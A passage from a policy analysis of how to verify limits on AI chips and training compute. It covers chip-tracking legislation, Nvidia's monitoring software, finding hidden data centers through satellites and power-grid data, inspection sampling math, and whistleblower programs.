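Congress is considering a much simpler system for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The bill would require exporters to protect advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a timed location check or a periodic audit at the customer's site.

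*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the committee's text at length and compares it with the original.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
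| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requirement to adopt stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If Congress enacted the committee's version this month, exporters might not need basic protection until December 2027, or stronger protection until about the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which is a real weakness given the staged inspection of Company-1's servers. The committee's text also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, which is the core of a chain of custody, officials could learn where a chip was but not whether it belonged there.

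The reporting rule is stronger. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. BIS would therefore eventually learn about chips that stopped responding.

The act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it, and that the Senate Banking chairman's backing on December 3 was the last approval needed. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, would also address remote access by Chinese companies, which location checks cannot detect. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he plans to propose next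 year that operators need a license to run an advanced chip, and that the license be verified before the chip can connect.

### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia has started its own version without waiting for the law. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites.

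This is the largest known deployment, but it covers a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold. It also did not test the tool against smugglers, since customers who adopted a free monitoring tool had little reason to cheat it. The evidence for timed checks is a separate demonstration on H100s, which Dorsey (2026) cites in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* to support the Chip Security Act. A better test would be to give a skilled team some chips and ask it to hide them.

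The new requirement would not apply to a buyer like Janford Realtor, which was not a cloud company. Nvidia would also be checking customers it depends on for revenue. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers to avoid that conflict of interest.

Nvidia now also wants neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates chips, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment. Such lists can help identify who uses the chips, which timing cannot do, but a customer can use a front company to rent chips as easily as to buy them.

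### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, who sponsors the bill and so is not neutral, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Public evidence supports his account. Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Nvidia has conceded it can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages. It is therefore hard to defend calling a rough location check infeasible, though it is fair to call it untested, at least against someone trying to defeat it.

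Nvidia has also campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its worry is partly commercial, because Chinese officials have accused it of building such features into its chips and foreign buyers may believe them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, replies that the act explicitly forbids these mechanisms. That overstates the passage it quotes, which only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. That passage alone would not stop Nvidia from installing one or a later Congress from requiring it, and Foster's licensing plan comes close to such a requirement.

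Privacy depends largely on what the system collects. A timed reply gives a chip's rough distance but no information about the data on it. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition of the chips, and rerunning declared work requires access to that work. To reduce the risk of abuse, Baker and colleagues would limit verification to operations using thousands of chips for months. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could switch off a rival's computers.

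Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a more basic objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary working for a Chinese one. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks to police remote rental, but a weak argument against using them to catch diversion, because a diverted chip is in breach simply by being in the wrong country.

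Honest customers would bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licensing rules were already adding work for customers who had passed background checks, though he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Supporters of the act argue that BIS could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went.

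## Finding undeclared data centers by their physical traces

Inspectors would need other means of finding chips sold before a register began. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset built from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, indicates roughly how many there are. Koopmanschap and Barten used it to estimate that the world had about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in July 2026. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but had identified the buildings housing only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total.

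Most of the chips without a known address are probably not hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large data centers and a regulator could ask a known owner where its chips are. The other 4.5 million are a harder problem. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of them, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers that Epoch cannot fully break down. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster that large would be about a hundred times the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

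Epoch found its sites mostly through documents. It drew candidates from public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company papers and satellite images.

### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other kinds of enforcement because of small sites. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites both deal with individual chips, so lowering the limit makes that work more expensive but not much harder in principle. A search has to find one building among all the others, and a smaller site also has fewer employees and records that could reveal it.

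The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster outside monitored facilities that has more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. The limit is low enough that three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would break it.

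The treaty would also ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes, running at full speed, could reach that limit, and when the treaty would require authorities to have them registered. The descriptions of buildings come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned size | What is visible from outside | Registered by |
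|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Substation, power lines, heat | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers too large for the building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

A 16-chip site looks harmless, but several sites can work together. Developers usually train a model in one building because the chips must constantly exchange updates. Newer methods, known as distributed training, let separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine the results periodically. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run divided among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They think a government set on breaking an agreement could easily afford to split a run this way, even if it cost 30 percent more.

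### What satellites can detect

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat distinguishes it most clearly from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. At that scale it needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Among American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters, 43 percent have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

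Other signs help reveal data centers of this size or larger. Scher and colleagues list the building's footprint, its electrical substation and the heat that infrared sensors detect. The largest sites also need high-voltage transmission lines. Such lines are visible even in public satellite images of other heavy electricity users, such as aluminum smelters.

Satellites are usually assumed to detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure comes from a single analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centers, and it found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four below that size, but the largest of those drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods.

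The limit is also more reliable when stated in megawatts than in chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts would run about 6,000 H100s. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an energy efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year, so the compute that fits under a fixed power limit would grow roughly 2.5-fold in two years.

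Finding a large data center does not reveal what it is for. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to non-AI work, according to figures that Scher and Thiergart cite. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all if governments let them in. Industrial plants with similar power use would lengthen the list, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a data center. These visits matter because analysts can see a site and still misjudge it, as they did with Iraq's plant at Tarmiya.

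Baker and colleagues also suggest asking data center suppliers, because these buildings need many specialized components besides chips. Deliberate concealment would weaken all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### Searching the power grid

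Electricity records, if the government can obtain them, can reveal much smaller sites than satellite images can. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts with their servers, and about 26 kilowatts with cooling. That is roughly what 20 American homes use, and it continues day and night. Such a load would be hard to hide in a home, so the search can concentrate on commercial and industrial customers.

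About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so the amount of power alone does not narrow the search enough. The pattern of use helps more, because most businesses use much less power at night and their average load is typically about half their peak. An AI site running around the clock has an average load close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month.

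Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic, arguing that a steady 100-kilowatt load is hard to tell from the loads of cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that run all night. Parshall's evidence is more specific, but most of the buildings in the sample belonged to universities and public bodies, so the sample may include few businesses of this kind. It also leaves out buildings that average 25 to 50 kilowatts, the range where a 16-chip site on its own meter would fall. A real search would probably produce more false suspects than the sample suggests.

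Finding a site that bypasses its meter requires a different check, called an energy balance. The utility measures the power entering part of its network, subtracts what customers' meters record and what the wires normally lose, and investigates any large remainder. The best-documented example is in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the theft involved about 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much power as 16 AI chips.

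The utility, BC Hydro, says it reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. It compared customers' smart meters with readings from about 9,000 points on its network, but it credits the reduction to its smart-meter program as a whole. The comparison can explain only part of the reduction, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro began adding the network readings to its search in October 2014. The numbers are the utility's own, and an opposition critic disputed them at the time.

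An energy balance detects only unpaid power use. Utilities look for theft because it costs them money, but they have no such reason to investigate an AI site that pays its bill, so a regulator would have to require them to do so.

Small sites are also harder to spot from further up the network. Parshall added the power use of a 16-chip site to real electricity readings from the California Institute of Technology. When the site switched on, software detected it at least 98 percent of the time at a single building's meter. At the campus's main supply, which carries about 20 times as much power, the software reported a site no more often than when there was none. False alarms are another problem, since one a day on each of the roughly 200,000 local power lines in the United States would add up to six million a month. Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendix containing these tests, so someone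 should repeat them before a government relies on them.

### How utilities get their leads

Power theft provides some evidence on how much people contribute to this kind of search. In 2013, five British electricity suppliers counted where their leads on theft came from. Meter readers and meter operators supplied 47 percent, while tip-offs, the police and other sources supplied 24 percent. Data analysis supplied only 8 percent. Meter readers notice something odd on a routine visit and have no part in the theft, so they are not quite insiders.

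Automated searches have improved since then. Malaysia's national utility detected 379 thefts through smart meters in 2021 and about 1,900 in 2025. In Spain, the utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found theft in 17 percent of them. Inspections prompted by public tips found theft about 20 percent of the time, roughly as often as Endesa's other inspections, but they accounted for only one case in twenty.

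### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

The grid search is weakest when a hidden site shares the meter of a larger business. The business pays for the power, so none is missing from the energy balance, and the business's own use can mask the extra load. Parshall assumes that an analyst would not notice a site using less than a fifth of its host's power. On that assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States could hide 16 chips, fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048, and about fifty could hide 20,000. Those fifty are refineries, steel mills and similar plants that authorities already monitor closely.

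Inspectors would have to visit some of these places, but random sampling means they need not visit them all. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the candidates hides chips. The chance that one randomly chosen place is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors need to choose *n* so that:

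1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* ≥ 0.95

If 1 place in 1,000 hides chips, *n* is 2,995 inspections. When *f* is small, *n* is about 3 divided by *f*, so violations half as common take about twice as many inspections.

Parshall applies this reasoning to a secret training run of 10^26 operations, which would need about 130 sites of 16 chips running for two years, or about one in every 1,800 of the 235,000 candidates. The formula gives about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year. Parshall's own figure is slightly lower because inspectors would not recheck places. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

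The next table gives Parshall's estimates of the inspections needed each year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

| Operations in the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | If every visit to a hidden site succeeds | If half of those visits fail | If visits succeed but inspectors do not know how large the sites are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |
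| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. This is a serious problem for the draft treaty, whose limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the smallest run in the table. On Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip sites could finish a run of that size within two years. Inspectors would need about 90,000 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding either one. Random inspection could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, but not, realistically, the treaty's limit of 10^24.

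Even the figure for 10^26 is optimistic, because it assumes meter data would expose every site using more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested a very simple check for a lasting 20 percent rise in monthly use, and it missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites. Adding the missed sites to the pool would nearly double the number of inspections. If half the visits to hidden sites also failed, the total would reach about 10,000 a year. That is still only a third of OSHA's workload, and a better check of the meter data would reduce the total.

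If 3,000 inspections found nothing, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the candidates hid chips. But among 235,000 candidates, that could still leave almost 235 hidden sites, more than enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Finding a site would prove a breach, but inspectors would still have to locate the others, probably through purchase records or the technicians who maintained them.

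The 95 percent target is a political choice. Parshall notes that a rational violator will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is lower than the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty. A 95 percent chance would deter anyone who expected to gain less than 19 times the penalty. A government that believed a leading AI model would transform its military power might expect to gain more than that.

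### Power, privacy and foreign grids

These estimates apply only to sites that draw power from the grid. Parshall excludes off-grid power, which Koopmanschap and Barten warn could become normal under American plans for data centers to supply their own electricity. Generating power on site can still leave a trace. American power plants report their output each month, so an industrial plant that diverted electricity to hidden chips would have to account for the difference.

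Privacy law may also limit what utilities can share. Sacramento's electricity utility sent police lists of heavy users 90 times to help them find cannabis growers. According to filings in a lawsuit over the practice, it lowered the threshold from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. A 16-chip site uses about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month, so a search for AI chips could set a much higher threshold and affect few households. American courts also give businesses less protection from searches than homes, and officials can get administrative warrants to inspect businesses.

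Foreign grids are the biggest obstacle. Parshall's method assumes that the government searching for hidden chips can trust the meter readings, which is reasonable at home. In another country, the readings would come from utilities that answer to the government under suspicion. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data easier to share than most intelligence, but a state hiding a data center would have a strong reason to alter the data before sharing it.

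Satellites can search for data centers without the host country's permission, but they are of little use for finding sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues do not count on satellites or power monitoring to find foreign clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, and instead rely mainly on declarations, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

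## Insiders at an undeclared data center

Whistleblowers could reveal sites that satellites and power records miss, but only if someone who knows about a site also knows it is illegal and has a safe way to report it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programs to complement other searches when a state is deliberately hiding its data centers.

### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about undeclared compute. The table adds neighbors, and estimates what each group would see.

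| Group | What they see | Would they know it is illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Location, size, unusual secrecy | Only if they can check whether the site is registered |
| Cooling and power engineers | A heat and power load typical of AI chips | They might suspect it |
| Chip suppliers | Number of chips, delivery address | Often, if the paperwork is false |
| Operators and security guards | The equipment, and whether inspectors ever visit | Probably, after a while |
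| AI researchers | What the chips are training | Yes, if they know the limits |
| Managers and officials | The decision to hide the site | Yes |
| Neighbors | Trucks, noise, new power lines | Rarely |

The US Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2017 that building a typical large data center employed about 1,700 local workers and that running one supported about 157 jobs. On that basis, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might involve about 1,000 people, and one with 100,000 might involve 5,000. A contractor could fit 1,000 chips into an existing building with perhaps 100 people, and ten people could install and use 16 chips. These are guesses, and a state that put secrecy before speed could manage with fewer people.

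Researchers add to the number of insiders. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably omit most data center and supplier staff. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and a secret project could now give much of the work to AI systems. Even if AI did all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be involved, including leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centers. They also suggest training the AI systems to report violations, though a violator could remove that training.

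Hiding a site can require more people. An underwater data center would be hidden from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal it. A state trying to defeat the security features in its chips would need specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that the few leading groups know each other. Inspectors could plausibly offer most of the leading researchers a chance to report.

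Ordinary workers can recognize a breach more easily when the rule is clear. Under the 16-chip limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a technician who unpacked a third eight-chip server outside a monitored site could tell something was wrong. If the authorities published the addresses of monitored sites, an electrician could tell too. Breaches of export controls are harder for workers to recognize, because a server's legality can depend on its license or on who ultimately owns the customer.

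### A simple leak model

Suppose that *N* people know about a site and that each has a chance *p* of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within *t* years is approximately:

1 − e^(−*Npt*)

At a site with 1,000 insiders over two years, if each insider has a 0.000004 chance of disclosing the site in a given year (*p*), the expected number of disclosures (*Npt*) is 0.008 and the chance of detection is under 1 percent. If *p* is 0.001, *Npt* is 2 and the chance of detection is about 86 percent, even though 999 of every 1,000 insiders stay silent in a given year.

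The lower rate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon be exposed. He used three real secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated *p* from that.

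| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. That was cautious for his purpose but would be pessimistic for a regulator who hopes that someone will talk.

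The headcounts are the weakest part of the calculation. The figure of 30,000 people for PRISM is the agency's entire staff. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Martin Robbins (2017) objects that the program may have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. If 300 people had known, the same method would give a rate 100 times higher, and a site with 1,000 insiders would have a 56 percent chance of exposure within two years. The rate therefore has to match the way *N* is counted, and Grimes's lowest rate applies when *N* includes everyone on the payroll, most of whom know nothing about the secret.

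Grimes's sample may also bias his results in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which would make people look more likely to talk than they are. Grimes concedes that this is possible but expects his high counts of the people involved to outweigh it, which nobody can check because the missing cases are still secret.

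Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect, before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013 and provided proof. For illicit compute, *p* should therefore mean the chance that someone makes a report that inspectors can confirm, which is lower than the chance that someone talks.

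The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, shows how much those two chances can differ. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people. If about 125,000 people worked on the project for two years, that is roughly 0.006 leaks per person per year, about 1,500 times Grimes's lowest rate. But most of the cases seem to have been careless talk, and the public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it. The Soviet Union learned of it much earlier because it had spies inside the project.

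Grimes's own formula also differs from the simple one. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a calculus error that Robbins had found, which affected only groups that shrink over time. A less obvious flaw is that the formula caps expected leaks at one per time period, however many people know. With yearly periods, it gives a 72 percent chance of a leak instead of 86 for the site with 1,000 insiders. When *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) switched to weekly periods, the time for a drug-company conspiracy to become almost certain to fail dropped from about three years to 45 weeks, although the leak rate was practically the same.

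The next table applies the simple formula to the rough headcounts above, over two years.

| H100-equivalents | People involved | *p* = 0.000004 | *p* = 0.000245 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 39% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 16 | 10 | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

Insiders are most likely to reveal large sites, which satellites can often find anyway, and they help least at the small sites where other methods also fail. Dividing a training run among many small sites could involve more people, and Baker and colleagues expect extremely decentralized projects to need many accomplices. But a government could keep the number down by sending the same dozen technicians to every site.

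The model also treats people as independent and interchangeable. A state can choose staff for their loyalty, watch them closely and tell most of them a cover story, which lowers both *N* and *p*.

### Asking citizens to report treaty breaches

Arms control experts have long hoped to raise *p* by making it normal and legal for citizens to report their own governments. In 1958 Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, published *Inspection for Disarmament*, a collection of studies on how inspectors might detect secret weapons production. One idea was "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report violations to an international body. Polls in several countries found wide support, but supporting the idea in a poll is much easier than informing on one's government, and no polls were taken in the Soviet Union.

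The physicist Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, wanted to add financial rewards for informants. His 1961 story "The Voice of the Dolphins", an imagined history of disarmament, includes large rewards for people who reveal secret violations.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, developed the idea furthest. In the early 1990s he called it "societal verification". He proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every country to give its citizens, by law, the right and the duty to report breaches to an international authority. Citizens who reported a breach would then be obeying their country's law rather than betraying their country.

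No major arms control treaty has adopted protections for citizens who report violations. A model treaty that campaigners drafted in 1997 included duties and protections for individuals, but the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not create a reporting channel for them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a government can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Governments have a reason to avoid such clauses, since a citizen who may report illegal weapons might also reveal legal military secrets.

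The idea survived in a weaker form that relies on outsiders, whereas Rotblat wanted to hear from people inside. Campaign groups have published *Landmine Monitor* since 1999 to track compliance with the landmine ban, which has no inspectorate of its own. In the 2010s American officials revived the term "societal verification" to mean analyzing social media and other public data. Outsiders can do this work without risking their careers, but they see only what has already become visible.

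### Current proposals

Plans for AI agreements have revived Rotblat's approach. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers to help find small sites and, along with interviews, to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* covers how to check such a ban in more detail. It lists eight ways of finding or preventing covert projects in rough order of priority, with whistleblowers first. It recommends anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It also suggests that world leaders announce that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense even when a superior orders it. As a precedent, it cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

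The plan from Baker and colleagues deals most directly with a state that tries to silence its own citizens. Ordinary encryption cannot protect an employee if the state has compromised their computer or has a camera on their screen. Baker and colleagues would therefore have employees visit a building that the inspectors have physically secured. The agreement would require the state to send relevant employees regularly, for visits of equal length, so that no one's visit would mark them as an informant.

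Inspectors would also help employees recognize a violation. In the secure building, an employee could read what the employer had declared about the employee's work and say whether it was true. A representative of each side would be present but unable to see the screen, so the inspectors would not learn the employer's secrets and the employer would not learn what the employee had read. Both sides would agree in advance on the questions inspectors could ask.

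The visits raise practical problems. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the most relevant ones. A state might also send impostors. Inspectors could check people's publications, test their knowledge and compare the number of staff with what is normal for such work. The impostors might also confess.

The gap is larger when the site is undeclared, because the state would deny that its staff exist and so would not send them. Regular visits could reach them only through people in other jobs, such as a chip supplier's delivery manager or a researcher whose colleagues have moved to a project they cannot discuss. Inspectors could also track leading researchers and ask about any who disappear from public work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of people relevant to the most advanced AI development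 in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to make tracking plausible, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

The same paper proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of its chips. Stings would catch volunteers and make real recruiters harder to trust. The paper also gives a speculative estimate that a legal ban would cut effort on forbidden research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The people who remained would probably be the most committed, and so the least likely to talk.

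Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" and cite strong precedent. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether even strong incentives would overcome a major state's precautions. Their caution seems better founded, because the successful reward programs involve companies operating under a government that wants the information, while in a secret national project the government is the offender.

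### Closed states

Iraq's nuclear program allows a rough estimate of *p* in a closed state. Iraq worked on calutrons for nine years before the first known defector described them. If an average of 10,000 people worked on the program, that is 90,000 person-years without a known report. If *p* had been above about 0.00003, the chance of going that long without a report would have been less than 5 percent. At or below that rate, a data center with 1,000 insiders would have at most a 6 percent chance of exposure in two years. The estimate is uncertain, because many workers did not know what they were building and an intelligence service may have kept an early report secret.

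Inspectors in Iraq had similar trouble getting interviews in early 2003. The chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on its terms. Some of those who refused may have feared their government, but they had no weapons stockpiles to reveal. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from the number of refusals whether people are afraid to talk or have nothing to reveal.

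*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would reassure governments, but an employee is unlikely to expose a secret site in front of an official from the state that runs it. Private interviews within agreed limits, which Baker and colleagues describe, are better suited to finding violations.

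Mordechai Vanunu's case shows what a state may do to someone who reveals its secrets. He worked as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant near Dimona until 1985 and photographed it before he left. In 1986 he gave his story and pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London. While the newspaper was checking them with experts, a Mossad agent persuaded him to travel to Rome, where Israeli agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. The newspaper published the story on October 5, five days after the abduction. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

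Israel has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret program Vanunu exposed did not breach it, and no international body had a duty to protect him. A secure building would have let him report without smuggling out photographs or waiting in a London hotel. But the photographs made his evidence convincing, and a spoken report would have needed an inspection to confirm it. Israel is also a democracy with a lively press. A harsher state could treat people it only suspected of informing as badly as Israel treated Vanunu, or worse.

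A state can also put pressure on whistleblowers through relatives who stay behind. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, went to the United States in 2009 without his wife and son. He returned to Iran the next year, and in 2016 Iran hanged him for giving secrets to the Americans. Extending asylum to families is therefore one of the more important proposals, but it works only if the family can leave before the state suspects anything. Inspectors would need to move the whistleblower and the family before checking the information, so they would protect some people whose stories turn out to be false.

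### Planted informants

A government could send a false informant to get inspectors into a rival's laboratories. The accused state could also plant informants among its own people to waste inspectors' time, discredit the reporting channel or learn what inspectors ask. Sincere informants can be wrong too, since they may mistake a lawful military computer center for a forbidden one. Even one fabricator can do damage, as Curveball did with the laboratories he invented.

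*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will flood governments with disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications, which will make human sources more important. That prediction supports meeting informants in person, but AI also makes deception easier, so an informant may bring convincing fake photographs and invoices.

Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes polygraphs as a way to prompt further inquiry, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people would flag 1,500 of 30,000 honest researchers, probably far more than the number of real violators.

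Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only when inspectors could confirm a report independently. This would discourage people who invent stories for money, but not those working for a government. The better safeguard against the second group is to ask for details that inspectors can check without entering the site, such as an address, a chip's serial number or the date of a delivery. Inspectors could compare these with satellite images, sales records and the accounts of people who do not know the informant. A false informant could pass some of these checks by describing a real building, so a report that passed them would justify requesting an inspection but not a finding of guilt.

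## Combining the sources: a workable mix for three kinds of rule

An informant's report becomes much stronger evidence when an independent measurement supports it. The probabilities used here to calculate how much stronger are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for illicit compute.

### Several chances to catch one breach

Suppose that insiders have a 40 percent chance of exposing a particular breach, trade records a 50 percent chance and location checks a 60 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

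0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Together they have an 88 percent chance of detecting the breach, although the best of them has only 60 percent alone.

Real sources often share a weakness. All three might report to one agency whose leaders do not want cases, or depend on access to a country that has shut inspectors out. If there is a 20 percent chance that such a weakness disables all three at once, the combined chance of detection falls from 88 percent to about 70 percent (0.8 × 0.88).

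Adding sources with the same weakness helps little. A fourth one with a 50 percent chance of detection would raise the total chance from 70 to 75 percent, and no number of them could raise it above 80. But if insiders, the weakest of the original three sources, could still report to a different agency during the shared failure, those three alone would reach 78 percent. A second place to report can therefore improve detection more than a new detection system.

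Both kinds of failure have close precedents. Former officials say that chip inquiries stalled inside the Commerce Department. The IAEA lost its cameras and most of its inspections in Iran because both needed Iran's consent, but satellites kept working. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, but most need the inspected state to cooperate, so if it refused, several could fail at once.

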